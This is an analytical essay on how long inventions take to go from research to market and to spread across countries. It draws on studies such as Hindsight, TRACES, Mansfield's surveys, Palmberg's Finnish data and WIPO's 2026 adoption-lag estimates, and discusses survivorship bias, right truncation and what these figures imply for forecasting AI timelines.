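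The results also depended on what the investigators were looking for. In *A review of the research origins of the LANCE weapon system*, a supplement to Hindsight, Brown re-examined one of the 20 systems, a battlefield missile, mainly to find more of its origins in research. Of the 57 events Brown described, 46 (81%) were research and 11 were exploratory development. In Hindsight as a whole, the share of science was 9%. The categories may not match exactly, but a gap that size suggests that investigators find more research when they look for it.

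Some evidence supports Hindsight's short window. In the systems it covered, the teams found fewer events as they looked back more than about five years before development. If older work had been the main source of ideas, one might expect more events towards the edge of the window. But the TRACES peak lies 20 to 30 years back, where the Hindsight teams hardly looked, and they relied on old files and engineers' memories, which are better for recent events.

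TRACES may also reflect a period that has since ended. With a 50-year window, Hindsight would have traced some of its weapons back to the early science of engines and flight. A study of today's missiles with the same window would start in the 1970s, when those fields were already mature, and might well reach Hindsight's result again. This is a guess, and someone would have to repeat the study to check it.

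*Project Hindsight Versus Traces* (Lane, 2023) is harsher, and accuses the National Science Foundation of using "very unscientific studies" to discredit an objective analysis. TRACES was a thin basis for a general claim. It had only five cases, a separate team classified the events for each, and its sponsor's budget depended on the value of non-mission research. But the Defense Department had an interest too. It examined only its own weapons and concluded that 85% of the events came from work it had funded directly. Hindsight's cut-off dates would also have hidden old science, whatever the National Science Foundation's motive for pointing this out.

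The dates matter more to a forecaster than the dispute over credit. The nine years from Hindsight and the 25 from TRACES measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless. Hindsight's figure is the typical delay for problem-solving science in a sample that excluded long delays, while TRACES's is the typical age of the curiosity-driven research behind five new products.

### From conception to realisation

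The National Science Foundation followed TRACES with a study by the Battelle research institute, published in 1973, which measured the time from when each innovation was first conceived to when it first became a usable product. This is much closer to what Enos measured, and using a single start date avoids averaging over dozens of contributing events.

The nine innovations that Klein cited in support of long patents took an average of 18.2 years to go from conception to realisation. The shortest lag was six years, for the videotape recorder, and the longest was 32, for the heart pacemaker. The other seven still average 18 years, so this mean, unlike Enos's, doesn't depend on a few extreme cases.

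Eighteen years is more than double the median in Enos's larger list. Battelle's cases were major innovations, like Mensch's, and three of the nine (the pill, the ferrites and the videotape recorder) came from TRACES, so the two samples overlap. Nine cases are too few to show whether important innovations really take longer or historians look harder for their beginnings. But the study does show that the average lag can still be long when the background science is excluded. Battelle counted from when someone conceived the innovation, so the crystal chemistry of 1895 would not have counted.

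### Asking the companies

In *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991), the economist Edwin Mansfield asked companies about all their recent products instead of choosing famous ones. He drew a random sample of 76 large American firms in seven industries: information processing, electrical equipment, chemicals, instruments, drugs, metals and oil. The firms accounted for about a third of sales in those industries.

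In a survey, research executives said that 11% of the products and 9% of the processes their firms introduced between 1975 and 1985 could not have been developed without recent academic research, or would have been delayed by at least a year. The share of products ranged from 1% in the oil industry to 27% in the drug industry. The executives said that academic work had given very substantial help to a further 8% of products and 6% of processes.

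The mean lag from the academic finding to the first commercial introduction was about seven years for innovations that depended on academic research, and 6.4 years for those that had only received substantial help from it. The standard error was about 0.6 years for each group, so the difference could easily be chance. In a 1998 update covering innovations from 1986 to 1994, Mansfield put the lag at about six years.

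Larger firms took longer. Mansfield fitted an equation in which the lag starts at 5.7 years and grows by 0.38 years for every billion dollars of annual sales. It predicts a lag of about six years for a company with sales of $1 billion and nine and a half years for one with $10 billion. Metals firms took nearly six years longer than other firms of the same size, but the sample included only six of them. Size and the metals industry together explained only 30% of the variation between firms.

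Two features of the design keep the average low. First, Mansfield counted only academic research from the 15 years before the innovation, so no lag could be longer than that. He chose the limit to be conservative, and he noted that some people, particularly in the drug industry, thought it too short. It would exclude an interval like the 39 years that Klein's table gives for silicones, which Mansfield said built on earlier work by academic chemists.

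Mansfield's survey also measured the lag from the last finding when an innovation needed several, whereas TRACES counted every finding, including the earliest. Starting from the last finding is arguably better for forecasting, because it measures the wait that remains once all the research is in place. The argument for long AI timelines also counts from the last key idea, and Mansfield's survey is one of the few sources that measure from the corresponding point.

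The 15-year limit may matter less than it seems. Mansfield compared his result with an earlier study by Gellman, which had no such limit and found a similar average lag of 7.2 years for innovations from 1953 to 1973 that were based on academic research. But Gellman was counting inventions that academics had conceived themselves. Inventing a product is a later step than discovering a fact it depends on, so Gellman's 7.2 years may be closer to a lag from invention to innovation, like Enos's median of eight.

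The survey also depends on what executives could remember or reconstruct. Some firms could only approximate the dates, and others couldn't give any. The lags of six to seven years apply to only about one product in five. The survey gives no lag for the rest, because the firms had neither needed recent academic research for them nor received very substantial help from it.

### Patents that cite papers

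Inventors and patent examiners often cite scientific papers, so researchers can measure part of the lag as the time from a paper's publication to a patent that cites it. They can do this for millions of cases without interviewing anyone.

The *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, puts the average time from a scientific article to its first patent citation at ten years. Patents receive citations from other patents much sooner. WIPO attributes the difference to the work of turning a scientific discovery into something industry can use. It discusses the figure in connection with "deep tech", a group of fields close to basic science that includes biotechnology, quantum computing and AI, but gives no separate average for AI.

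The ten-year figure leaves out the time from patent to product. If Enos would have dated the invention to roughly the time of the patent, adding his median of eight years from invention to first sale gives a total of about 18 years. This sum is crude because it adds a median to a mean and assumes that the first patent to cite a paper leads to something that reaches the market. Mansfield's firms took only seven years to get from finding to product, but he asked about the last finding that a successful product depended on, and left out anything older than 15 years. The ten-year average includes many papers that no one urgently needed, and some that an inventor or examiner cited only as background.

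Most research doesn't connect to a patent so directly. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Ahmadpoor and Jones looked for the shortest chain of citations between 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. A patent is one step from an article it cites, and two steps from an article cited by one of the papers or patents it cites. They found that 61% of patents led back to some research article, and that 80% of the articles with at least one citation led forward to some patent. The typical distance was two to four steps.

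Each step takes time, so research several steps away from any patent should generally be older when it reaches one, as the early crystal chemistry was for ferrites. The chains also support the National Science Foundation's side of the old dispute, since most patents have some science behind them if one follows the citations far enough. But a citation can't show whether the inventor needed the paper or would have been later without it, which is what Mansfield had to ask the companies.

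## How much do the figures depend on which dates and inventions are counted?

The averages so far range from about six years in Mansfield's survey to 30 in Haustein and Neuwirth's list. Some of the spread comes from the dates researchers chose, and some from the inventions. Xerography shows the effect of the dates alone, because Enos, Bright and Battelle all measured its lag.

### One copier, five lags

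A xerographic machine projects a page onto an electrically charged plate. Light drains the charge where the page is white, powder sticks to the remaining charge, and heat fuses the powder onto plain paper. Myers, a scientist who joined Xerox in 1964, tells the history in *Xerography*. Chester Carlson, a patent attorney with a physics degree, first applied for a patent in October 1937 and made his first image a year later. He approached more than 20 companies between 1938 and 1944, without success. Then Battelle, the institute that later measured the lag, agreed to develop the process. Haloid, a small maker of photographic paper that later became Xerox, joined in 1947.

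Haloid's first machine, the Model A of 1949, required the operator to carry out every step, and a skilled operator needed four minutes per copy. The Xerox 914 of 1959 made seven copies a minute at the press of a button.

| Start event | End event | Lag in years | Whose dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image, 1938 | Model A introduced, 1949 | 11 | Myers |
| Invention, 1937 | First sale, 1950 | 13 | Enos |
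| Carlson begins work, 1934 | Income covers the year's costs, 1955–57 | 21 to 23 | Bright |
| First conception, 1937 | First realisation, 1959 | 22 | Battelle |
| Carlson begins work, 1934 | Office copier, about 1960 | About 25 | Bright |

Each end event marks a different stage. The first sale shows that somebody would pay for the machine, although Myers remembers the Model A as something like a physics lab exercise, interesting to technical people and a bother to office workers. The break-even date shows when the business could support itself, though still by serving printers. Offices did not change until the 914, about ten years after the first sale. Myers cites estimates that the world made about 20 million copies in 1955, largely with carbon paper, and 9.5 billion in 1964.

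For xerography, the choice of end event changes the lag by about ten years, and the choice of start event changes it by no more than four. The start event can easily matter more, as with the Burton cracking process, where the lag is either 24 years or three depending on which start event is used.

One study's end date is sometimes another's start date. In the Battelle table that Klein reproduced, the videotape recorder arrived in 1956, six years after its conception. Gross and colleagues say the video cassette recorder, the later consumer product, was invented in 1956. Both choices are defensible, but two forecasters using them in 1956 would have reached opposite views of how far along video recording was.

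Studies that follow a technology to widespread use have even more room for choice. Gross and colleagues found thresholds in the literature ranging from 1% to 50% of the potential market, and one writer used a quarter of the world's energy supply. Their own threshold was 20% of peak use, but many of their products haven't peaked, and for those they treated current use as the peak. If ten million units of a product are in use today, the threshold is two million, which the product may have passed years ago. If use eventually peaks at 50 million, the threshold becomes ten million, which the product is only reaching now. The measured lag would then be several years longer, even though the historical record hadn't changed.

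### What lists of successes leave out

Survivorship bias enters when researchers choose their cases. Gross and colleagues, like Enos in his work on cracking processes, deliberately chose only successes, largely because these had good data and policymakers would recognise them. That is reasonable for a study of how long successful products take, but less helpful to someone with a new invention who wants to know whether it will be on sale in ten years.

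Suppose that 40 of 100 inventions eventually reach the market, and that half of those 40 do so within eight years. A historian who studies only the successes will correctly report a median lag of eight years. But each of the 100 inventions had only a 20% chance of reaching the market within eight years. If only ten had succeeded, with the same spread of lags, the median would still be eight years, but the chance would have been 5%.

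The bias can also distort the measured lag. If investors usually lose patience after ten years, many inventions that needed fifteen will count as failures, and the lag among the survivors will look too short. The tendency to trace important inventions further back may make the lag look longer, and these lists don't show which effect is larger.

Xerography could easily have dropped out of the record. Carlson found a developer, Battelle, in 1944 only because one of its employees, Russell Dayton, came to consult him about an unrelated patent. Haloid later put $12.5 million into the 914 copier, equal to all its profits for a decade, and borrowed more. Myers thinks the company would have gone under if the machine had failed. If Carlson had given up in 1943, the lists would have omitted xerography and its long lag.

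### Ordinary innovations in Finland

Most lists also favour famous inventions, which are a small and unusual part of what companies bring to market. Palmberg (2002), in *Successful innovation*, used a much broader sample of 598 innovations that Finnish manufacturers commercialised during the 1980s and 1990s. Researchers at VTT, Finland's technical research centre, had found them through literature reviews, large firms' annual reports and expert opinion, and then surveyed the firms. Each product had to be technologically new or significantly improved from the firm's point of view. The firms considered close to 80% of the products new to the world market, but few would appear on a list of famous inventions.

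The mean time from the basic idea to commercialisation was 3.5 years and the median was two. The mean time from commercialisation to break-even, which Palmberg treated as the point when the product began to generate a positive cash flow, was 2.3 years and the median was one. The two means add up to just under six years, whereas Bright proposed that radical innovations usually need more than ten to reach a similar point. Palmberg found only one comparable study, of 73 innovations from small American firms, in which each stage took about a year and a half on average.

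The averages varied by industry and type of product:

| Finnish innovations | Mean years from idea to market | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 6.6 | 4.5 |
| Instruments | 4.1 | 3 |
| Electronics | 3.7 | 2 |
| Machinery | 3.1 | 2 |
| Foodstuffs | 2.6 | 2 |
| High complexity, all industries | 4.5 | 3 |
| Low complexity, all industries | 2.8 | 2 |

Palmberg then estimated the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Complex products, which combined several technologies, still took longer to reach the market, as did products in the chemicals sector. Innovations that drew on work with universities or research organisations took longer to reach the market and to break even, while those that began with customer demand or a market niche were quicker to do both. Competition shortened only the time to break-even. Patented products took longer to break even, perhaps because they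 needed more development. Firm size made no clear difference.

In the Finnish data, products that were entirely new to the firm took an average of 3.6 years to reach the market, against 3.4 for improvements to existing ones. This gives little support to the idea that the famous inventions took longer because they were more novel, though novelty to one firm is a weak measure of how radical an invention is.

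The choice of start event probably explains part of the gap. Palmberg counted from the basic idea for the particular product and acknowledged that this leaves out earlier incremental work, which could make the times too short. If Haloid had answered such a survey and counted from its 1947 agreement with Battelle, it would have reported two years to the Model A, the same as the Finnish median.

So neither sample gives a neutral base rate. The famous inventions may look more like a technology that someone expects to be important, but they became famous by succeeding, and nobody can tell in advance which new inventions will become famous. Complexity and dependence on university research are more useful for choosing a reference class because a forecaster can often observe them at the start.

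Palmberg's sample has a survivorship problem too, since it contains only products that reached the market. The break-even averages also omit 167 of the 511 products with usable dates, because those had not broken even when the survey ended. When Palmberg's model included these 167 products, exporting shortened the time to break-even. But among the products that had broken even, exported ones took longer on average, 2.5 years compared with 1.25 for the others. This may be because products sold only in Finland tended to break even quickly or not at all, and the average counted only the quick ones.

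### The chance of arrival after a long wait

Palmberg could include unfinished cases by using survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. Its basic quantity is the survival function S(t), which here is the share of inventions not yet on the market after t years. It starts at S(0) = 1 and falls as inventions reach the market.

A forecaster usually meets an invention that has already been waiting for some time, and the average lag from the date of invention is then the wrong figure to use. Of every 100 inventions, 100 × S(t) are still waiting after t years, and 100 × S(t + s) will still be waiting s years after that. The difference is the number that arrive in between. Dividing it by the number still waiting at t gives the chance of arrival within the next s years:

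chance = (S(t) − S(t + s)) / S(t)

Of Enos's 35 products, 13 took longer than ten years to reach the market, so S(10) is 13/35, or 0.37. Six took longer than twenty, so S(20) is 6/35, or 0.17. A product that has already waited ten years therefore has a (0.37 − 0.17) / 0.37, or 54%, chance of reaching the market within another ten, since seven of the 13 remaining products did so.

When s is one year, the formula gives the chance of arrival in the coming year. For the Finnish innovations, this chance rose for about two years after the basic idea and then declined. The decline doesn't necessarily mean that waiting makes a project less likely to finish. If half of all projects have a 50% chance of finishing in any year and the other half have a 10% chance, the average chance is 30% in the first year. By the fifth year it has fallen to 13%, even though no project has become less likely to finish,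 because most of the fast ones have already finished. Palmberg warned that unmeasured differences between innovations can produce this effect.

The calculation from Enos's list assumes that every invention arrives eventually. To drop that assumption, let q be the share that never arrive, and let S(t) describe only the rest. The share still waiting after t years is then q + (1 − q) × S(t), and the formula becomes:

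chance = (1 − q) × (S(t) − S(t + s)) / (q + (1 − q) × S(t))

The next table applies it to Enos's list with three illustrative values of q. For example, a q of one half adds 35 hypothetical failures to the 35 real successes.

| Years already waited | Enos products still waiting | Chance of arrival within ten more years if all arrive | If half never arrive | If four in five never arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
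| 0 | 35 | 63% | 31% | 13% |
| 10 | 13 | 54% | 15% | 5% |
| 20 | 6 | 50% | 7% | 2% |

In the list of successes, twenty years of waiting hardly affects the outlook. When failures are included, the chance drops steeply, because a long wait is evidence that the invention will never arrive. If half of all inventions fail, 35 of the 41 still waiting after twenty years are failures. The percentages in the bottom row are very rough because they are based on only six real products.

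It is hard to find a value for q. The SAPPHO project, which British researchers ran in the 1970s, studied both failures and successes in chemicals and instruments. But as Palmberg recounts, it compared them in pairs to find out what distinguished them, so the share of failures in the sample is a result of the study's design and not an estimate of q.

Even a complete record of inventions would leave some doubt, because a very slow success looks the same as a failure until it succeeds. By Enos's dates, the fluorescent lamp was invented in 1859 and went on sale in 1938, so a researcher compiling a list in 1930 could reasonably have counted it as a failure.

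## Have the lags become shorter?

Most of the inventions behind these averages date from before 1960. If lags have shrunk since then, forecasters should give the old cases less weight and expect a new technology sooner than Enos's list suggests. But three different intervals could have shrunk: the time from invention to first sale, the time a technology takes to reach other countries, and the time people take to go from having access to a technology to using it heavily. Each can change without the others, and the evidence is much better for some of them.

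### Lynn's 20 innovations

In 1964 the US Congress, worried that automation was causing unemployment, ordered a study of the pace of technological change. The National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress agreed with "the common belief that things happen faster nowadays" in its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966). It relied mainly on Frank Lynn, who had examined 20 major innovations for the Commission, for its evidence on the lag from discovery to market.

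Lynn divided the lag into two parts, incubation and commercial development. Incubation begins with the basic discovery and the proof that it is technically feasible, and ends when someone sees its commercial potential and commits money to developing it. Commercial development then lasts until the product or process is on the market.

| Period | Incubation (mean years) | Commercial development (mean years) | Total |
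|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 30 | 7 | 37 |
| 1920–1944 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| 1945–1964 | 9 | 5 | 14 |

The total fell by 23 years, and shorter incubation accounts for 21 of them. By these figures, companies had become much quicker to notice a useful discovery but only slightly quicker to turn it into a product. AI companies already follow the research closely, so they would have little incubation time left to save.

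With 20 innovations in three periods, each average covers about seven cases, though the Commission did not give the exact numbers. The mix of cases may also have changed. Consumer innovations took 20 years on average, and industrial ones took 34. Innovations developed with federal money took 19 years, and privately funded ones took 31. If these averages held throughout, a complete switch from industrial to consumer innovations would explain 14 years of the 23-year decline, and a complete switch from private to federal money would explain 12. A partial shift in both might explain a good deal of it.

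The National Commission used the figures much as AI forecasters use them today. It estimated that a major discovery might take 14 years to reach its first commercial use and perhaps another five to have a large effect on the economy. It concluded that most discoveries that would matter economically by 1976 must already be in a recognisable stage of commercial development.

### The rebuttal from Battelle and Klein

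A decade later, Klein argued that the popular belief in acceleration had no support and that little had changed. Part of his evidence came from Battelle's nine innovations. The three completed since 1960 had taken 19 years on average, compared with 18 for all nine, and Battelle saw no evidence that the lags were getting shorter.

Nine cases can't show much about a trend. One of the three recent innovations was the heart pacemaker, which took 32 years, and the other two averaged only 12.5. The earliest innovation Battelle studied, hybrid corn, reached use in 1933. The study had no cases from before 1920, when Lynn's lags were longest, so it could have missed the fall from 37 years to 24.

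The two studies disagree about the years after the war. Seven of Battelle's innovations reached use between 1945 and 1964, after an average of almost 18 years. Lynn's average for that period was 14 years, even though Lynn started counting from the basic discovery, which usually comes before anyone conceives the product.

### How unfinished cases can create a trend

Right truncation could produce a table like Lynn's even if lags had never changed. Suppose inventors make the same number of inventions every year, and lags are always spread evenly from one to 40 years, with a mean of 20.5. In 1964 a researcher lists all the inventions that have reached the market and groups them by year of invention. Inventions from 1945 appear on the list only if they reached the market within 19 years, and inventions from 1963 only if they did so within one year.

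In general, inventions made k years before the study (for k up to 40) can show only lags from 1 to k, which average (k + 1)/2. The number of them on the list is proportional to k. The mean for everything invented from 1945 to 1963 is therefore:

mean = (sum of k(k + 1)/2 for k = 1 to 19) / (sum of k for k = 1 to 19) = 1,330 / 190 = 7 years

The same calculation for the earlier periods gives a steady decline:

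| Year of invention | Share on the market by 1964 | Mean lag the researcher finds | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1885–1919 | 100% | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| 1920–1944 | 79% | 17 | 20.5 |
| 1945–1963 | 25% | 7 | 20.5 |

The apparent lag falls by two thirds, slightly more than the 62% fall in Lynn's table. But this happens only if the researcher groups cases by the date of invention or another event near the start of the lag.

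The Commission did not say how Lynn grouped the innovations, but its figures rule out grouping by date of discovery. All 20 began commercial development between 1885 and 1950, so any discovered in 1945 or later had an incubation of at most five years, but incubation in the latest group averaged nine years. Lynn must have used a later event, most likely the start of commercial development, since both the selection and the first period begin in 1885.

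If so, right truncation can't explain the fall in incubation, because incubation had already ended by the time an innovation entered a group. Truncation could have removed projects that started around 1950 and were still unfinished in the mid-1960s, but that would matter little because development usually took five to eight years.

Grouping inventions by a late event also biases the average lag, though less. When the number of inventions grows every year, recent inventions outnumber old ones, so a larger share of the products reaching the market at any time have short lags. In the example above, steady growth of 3% a year would lower the average from 20.5 years to about 17. Faster growth in research after the war might therefore explain a few years of the decline in Lynn's table, but probably not most of it.

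In the 20 chemical innovations in Klein's article, the apparent trend depends on how the innovations are grouped. If they are grouped by year of invention, lags seem to have shrunk, from a median of 10.5 years for the eight invented before 1925 to 6.5 years for the 12 invented later. If they are grouped by year of commercial success, the same lags seem to have grown, from a median of seven years for the 11 that succeeded before 1940 to 11 years for the nine that succeeded later. The second result is no more reliable than the first, because the list covers only twentieth-century inventions, and a product that succeeded by 1913 could therefore not have had a very long lag.

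A better test would take all inventions at least ten years old, including failures, and measure what share reached the market within ten years. None of these lists includes failures. Mansfield's surveys avoid the worst of the truncation because they grouped innovations by the year they came out. The lag fell only from about seven years to six between the first survey and the update. The evidence for a faster first sale therefore comes mainly from Lynn's few cases, where the largest fall happened before the Second World War.

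### Arrival in other countries

Economists have far more data on how quickly technologies cross borders. They measure this by the adoption lag, the number of years from a technology's invention anywhere in the world to its first use in a given country. The main source is the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT) dataset, which covers 104 technologies in more than 150 countries over 200 years (Comin and Mestieri, *Technology Diffusion*, 2013). It records how much each country used a technology relative to its population or economy, for example the tonnes of steel made in electric arc furnaces per person.

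CHAT often has no record of the first use, so economists infer the date from the shape of the later growth. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, developed the method. Leaving out an adjustment for income, the curve for one technology in one country is roughly:

log of use = a + b × year + c × ln(year − year of invention − adoption lag)

The number a moves the whole curve up or down, and shows how intensively the country uses the technology. A longer adoption lag moves the curve to the right. The logarithm at the end makes growth fast just after the technology arrives and slower later. If c is 1 and we ignore the long-run trend, b, use of a technology that arrived five years ago will double over the next five years, as the term in brackets goes from 5 to 10. If the technology arrived 50 years ago, the term goes from 50 to 55 and use grows by only 10%. A country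 whose growth in use is slowing sharply has therefore probably had the technology for only a short time.

Comin and Mestieri estimated the trend and the curvature from data for the United States, Britain and France, which have long and reliable records. They assumed that the trend and curvature were the same in every country, and then estimated each country's lag and intensity of use. They discarded imprecise estimates and those that put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention, which left about two thirds of the estimates.

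Comin and Hobijn applied their method to 15 technologies in 166 countries and found an average adoption lag of 45 years. The lag was about four years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented. On that trend, the average lag would be about 20 years shorter for a technology invented in 1950 than for one invented in 1900.

WIPO extended this work in its 2026 report. The estimates come from a background paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, which covers 31 technologies and 139 countries and adds mobile networks, electric vehicles, and wind and solar power. The average adoption lag is 41 years. Some of the technologies are:

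| Technology | Year of invention in the paper | Average adoption lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 51 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

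Fink and colleagues say that the lag fell from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000 ones. The 15-year figure doesn't match their results, because the only post-2000 technologies are 3G and 4G, with lags of seven and two years. Averaging their country estimates gives about 55 years for pre-1950 technologies and 17 for all later ones, so the 15-year figure probably describes the whole period after 1950.

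These figures group technologies by date of invention, so right truncation distorts them. The data end in 2023, so no country could show a lag of more than 14 years for 4G. The telephone took 51 years on average to arrive, but a tenth of countries had it within about a year, so an economist writing in 1890 would have seen mostly quick arrivals. Truncation is only a minor problem for 4G, since WIPO reports that coverage is close to its maximum worldwide.

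A bigger concern is that Fink and colleagues included only major technologies already in wide use in both rich and poor countries. A technology from 2001 that needs 40 years to spread that widely can't be on the list yet, even if there are many like it.

Personal computers and cellphones are better evidence, because slow arrivals have had 50 years to show up. In 99% of the countries with usable estimates, both had arrived within 19 years of their invention. Truncation can't explain why this is so much shorter than the half century for the telegraph and the telephone. New technologies now reach other countries much faster, at least for technologies like these.

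It is less clear that the fall is speeding up. Fink and colleagues found that, among technologies from before 1990, lags were 0.9% shorter for each year newer the technology was. Among later technologies, they were 5.7% shorter. But the later group consists of 2G, 3G and 4G, three versions of one technology. Improving a service that already has operators and customers is closer to Enos's beta phase than to introducing a new one. The estimates for these networks are also unreliable. Only 23 of the 110 countries with 2G data had usable estimates, perhaps because the data start nine years after the launch. For 4G, at least a tenth of the estimates put its arrival before its invention. An error of a few years matters much more when the average lag is two years than it does for a technology with a long lag, such as steamships.

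### Does generative AI have a lag of almost zero?

Generative AI is the newest point on WIPO's chart of adoption lags, at close to zero. That would be the shortest lag in 250 years. In *Does technology spread faster than ever before?* (2026), Fink and colleagues likewise write that it spread around the world "within a few days".

WIPO apparently based the near-zero point for generative AI on the fact that ChatGPT had users in almost every country within days of its release in November 2022. On that basis, the count starts with the release of a product, although WIPO mentions that AI and machine learning had been around for decades. The point also doesn't come from the method used for the rest of the chart. The newest of the paper's 31 technologies is 4G, and WIPO says a few pages later that it left generative AI out of the analysis because the long-run data don't exist yet.

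Other start dates are inconsistent too. Fink and colleagues count 2G, 3G and 4G from their commercial launches, but solar power from the Bell Laboratories cell and electric vehicles from a General Motors prototype. Each technology has one start date for all countries, so moving that date by a year changes the average lag by a year. WIPO also reproduces International Energy Agency dates that can be used to roughly recalculate the lags for the three energy technologies. For generative AI, the obvious alternative start is the transformer.

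| Technology | Start event and lag in WIPO's chart | Alternative start event and resulting lag |
|---|---|---|
| Solar power | Silicon cell, 1954: 56 years | Market introduction, 1983: 27 years |
| Electric vehicles | Prototype, 1973: 37 years | Market introduction with lithium-ion batteries, 2008: 2 years |
| Wind power | First reliable multi-megawatt turbine, 1978: 23 years | Prototype, 1957: 44 years |
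| Generative AI | Release of ChatGPT, 2022: about 0 | Transformer, 2017: about 5 years |

WIPO's example of a recent technology that spread slowly is the electric vehicle. If the lag is measured from when lithium-ion models reached the market, it is the same as for 4G. The comparison is rough, because the electric vehicle data begin only in 2010, but it shows how much the contrast between digital and physical technologies can depend on the start date.

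Five years would still put generative AI among the fastest technologies on the list, just ahead of the internet. Nearly all of that time passed before the release of ChatGPT, and use abroad followed almost immediately. The United States produced more than 70% of the traffic to generative AI services at launch and about 25% a month later. WIPO attributes this fast spread to the internet and to devices that people already owned. A forecaster can reasonably expect the next AI product to reach other countries within days, but the short lag between release and use abroad is not evidence that the next AI idea will become a product quickly.

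### Heavy use

Once a technology is available, households seem to take it up faster than they used to. WIPO cites a study by Christophe Van den Bulte of 31 electrical products that went on sale in the United States between 1923 and 1996. In the middle of the century, a product could take more than a decade to go from limited household use to near saturation. By the 1980s that time had roughly halved. Van den Bulte attributed this to rising incomes, low unemployment, changes in the population and the nature of the products, some of which could use existing broadcast networks.

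The evidence for businesses is older and weaker. Lynn found that new technologies spread through the economy considerably faster between the world wars than before the First World War, but only slightly faster after 1945. The National Commission also cited early work by Mansfield on 12 innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways. After the first firm in an industry adopted an innovation, it took between one and 15 years for half the firms to do so. There was only a slight and unclear tendency for newer innovations to spread faster.

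Technologies that reached a country early have not always been used heavily there. Comin and Mestieri describe the usage lag, the number of years since the United States used a technology as intensively as another country does now. Uruguay produced as much electricity per person in 1990 as the United States had in 1949, a usage lag of 41 years, though electricity had arrived in Uruguay long before 1990. Fink and colleagues estimate that the internet took only six years to reach the average country, but the average country used it only about 44% as intensively as the advanced economies did.

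For technologies from before 1990, Fink and colleagues found that the gap in intensity between rich and poor countries was generally wider the newer the technology. For 2G, 3G and 4G it was narrower, and poorer countries were ahead on 4G. But the data for these networks cover everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, so they show that operators made the service available quickly but don't measure how much people used it.

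## Which stages take up the time?

A forecaster who expects research to get faster needs to know how much of the lag was spent on research and how much on building factories, getting approval or finding customers. The total length of the lag doesn't show this breakdown.

James Bright, whose proposition about ten to twenty-five years Klein was defending, divided innovation into eight stages. Klein describes each of them, and the last column here sorts them into broader kinds of work:

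| Bright's stage | What happens | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discovery, or recognition of a need | Someone finds a new effect or notices a problem worth solving | Research |
| 2. Theory or design concept | An imperfect first idea gives the work a direction | Research |
| 3. Laboratory verification | An experiment confirms the principle | Research |
| 4. Laboratory demonstration | A rough model does the intended job | Engineering |
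| 5. Field or full-scale trial | The invention works under normal conditions | Engineering, scale-up and, for some products, approval |
| 6. Commercial introduction | Customers buy it, believing it is reliable enough | Market and, for some products, further approval |
| 7. Initial commercial success | The factory starts up, and a year's income covers the year's costs | Scale-up and market |
| 8. Proliferation | People find new uses for the product or its principle | Market |

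Many innovations need little new research. Most begin when someone recognises a need, and the design concept may simply combine existing science and technology. Bright lists exceptions that began with a discovery, such as penicillin and the laser.

Klein argued that the number of stages alone made eight years a very conservative estimate. That follows only if the stages take at least a year each on average and each one starts only after the previous one is finished. Half of the Finnish innovations in Palmberg's sample reached the market within two years of the basic idea. The stages can also differ greatly in length. Xerography reached stage 3 in 1938, four years after Carlson began work, but took another 11 years to reach stage 6.

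### Why the stages don't simply add up

Companies often work on several parts of a project at once. *Product Development in the World Auto Industry* (Clark, Chew and Fujimoto, 1987) describes such projects in terms of a critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay holds up the whole project. Tasks off this path have some slack, so a delay in one of them holds up the project only if it exceeds the slack.

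Suppose a new car's engine takes 24 months to design and its body takes 18. Work on both starts at the same time, and the complete car then needs 12 months of testing. The tasks add up to 54 months, but the project takes only 36. Designing the body ten times faster wouldn't shorten the project at all, and designing the engine ten times faster would shorten it by only six months, because testing would then have to wait for the body.

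Clark and colleagues compared how long 29 projects at 20 car companies took from the start of concept work to the car's introduction. Japanese projects took 42.6 months on average, American ones 61.9 and European ones 62.6. The Japanese cars were generally simpler, but leaving out the smallest models adds only about a month to the Japanese average.

Overlapping stages is riskier when the technology is new. If engineers start a stage before they have settled the design in the previous one, they may have to throw the work away. The car makers were developing new versions of a familiar product, with little doubt that it would work.

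Stages also repeat. Engineers draw a part, build a prototype, test it and often go back to the drawings. Gross and colleagues stress that research rarely ends when a product goes on sale. Haloid, for instance, was already selling xerographic machines while it developed the 914 copier.

### Before and after market introduction

Gross and colleagues split the lag into just two stages, before and after market introduction, which makes their 13 technologies easier to compare. The second stage ends at widespread use, meaning 20% of peak use. The last column of this table shows how long each technology would have taken if the first stage had been ten times faster.

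| Technology and market | Years from invention to market | Years from market to widespread use | Total | Total with a first stage ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, US | 23 | 46 | 69 | 48.3 |
| Solar power, Germany | 37 | 18 | 55 | 21.7 |
| Combined-cycle gas power, UK | 26 | 20 | 46 | 22.6 |
| Cathode ray tube television, US | 26 | 18 | 44 | 20.6 |
| Wind power, Denmark | 22 | 18 | 40 | 20.2 |
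| Nuclear power, France | 18 | 21 | 39 | 22.8 |
| Compact fluorescent lamp, UK | 5 | 27 | 32 | 27.5 |
| Mobile phone, US | 13 | 16 | 29 | 17.3 |
| Video cassette recorder, UK | 19 | 8 | 27 | 9.9 |
| Lithium-ion battery, worldwide | 12 | 15 | 27 | 16.2 |
| LED lamp, UK | 10 | 14 | 24 | 15.0 |
| Cash card, UK | 7 | 15 | 22 | 15.7 |
| LCD television, worldwide | 5 | 15 | 20 | 15.5 |
| Median | 18 | 18 | 32 | 20.2 |
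| Mean | 17.2 | 19.3 | 36.5 | 21.0 |

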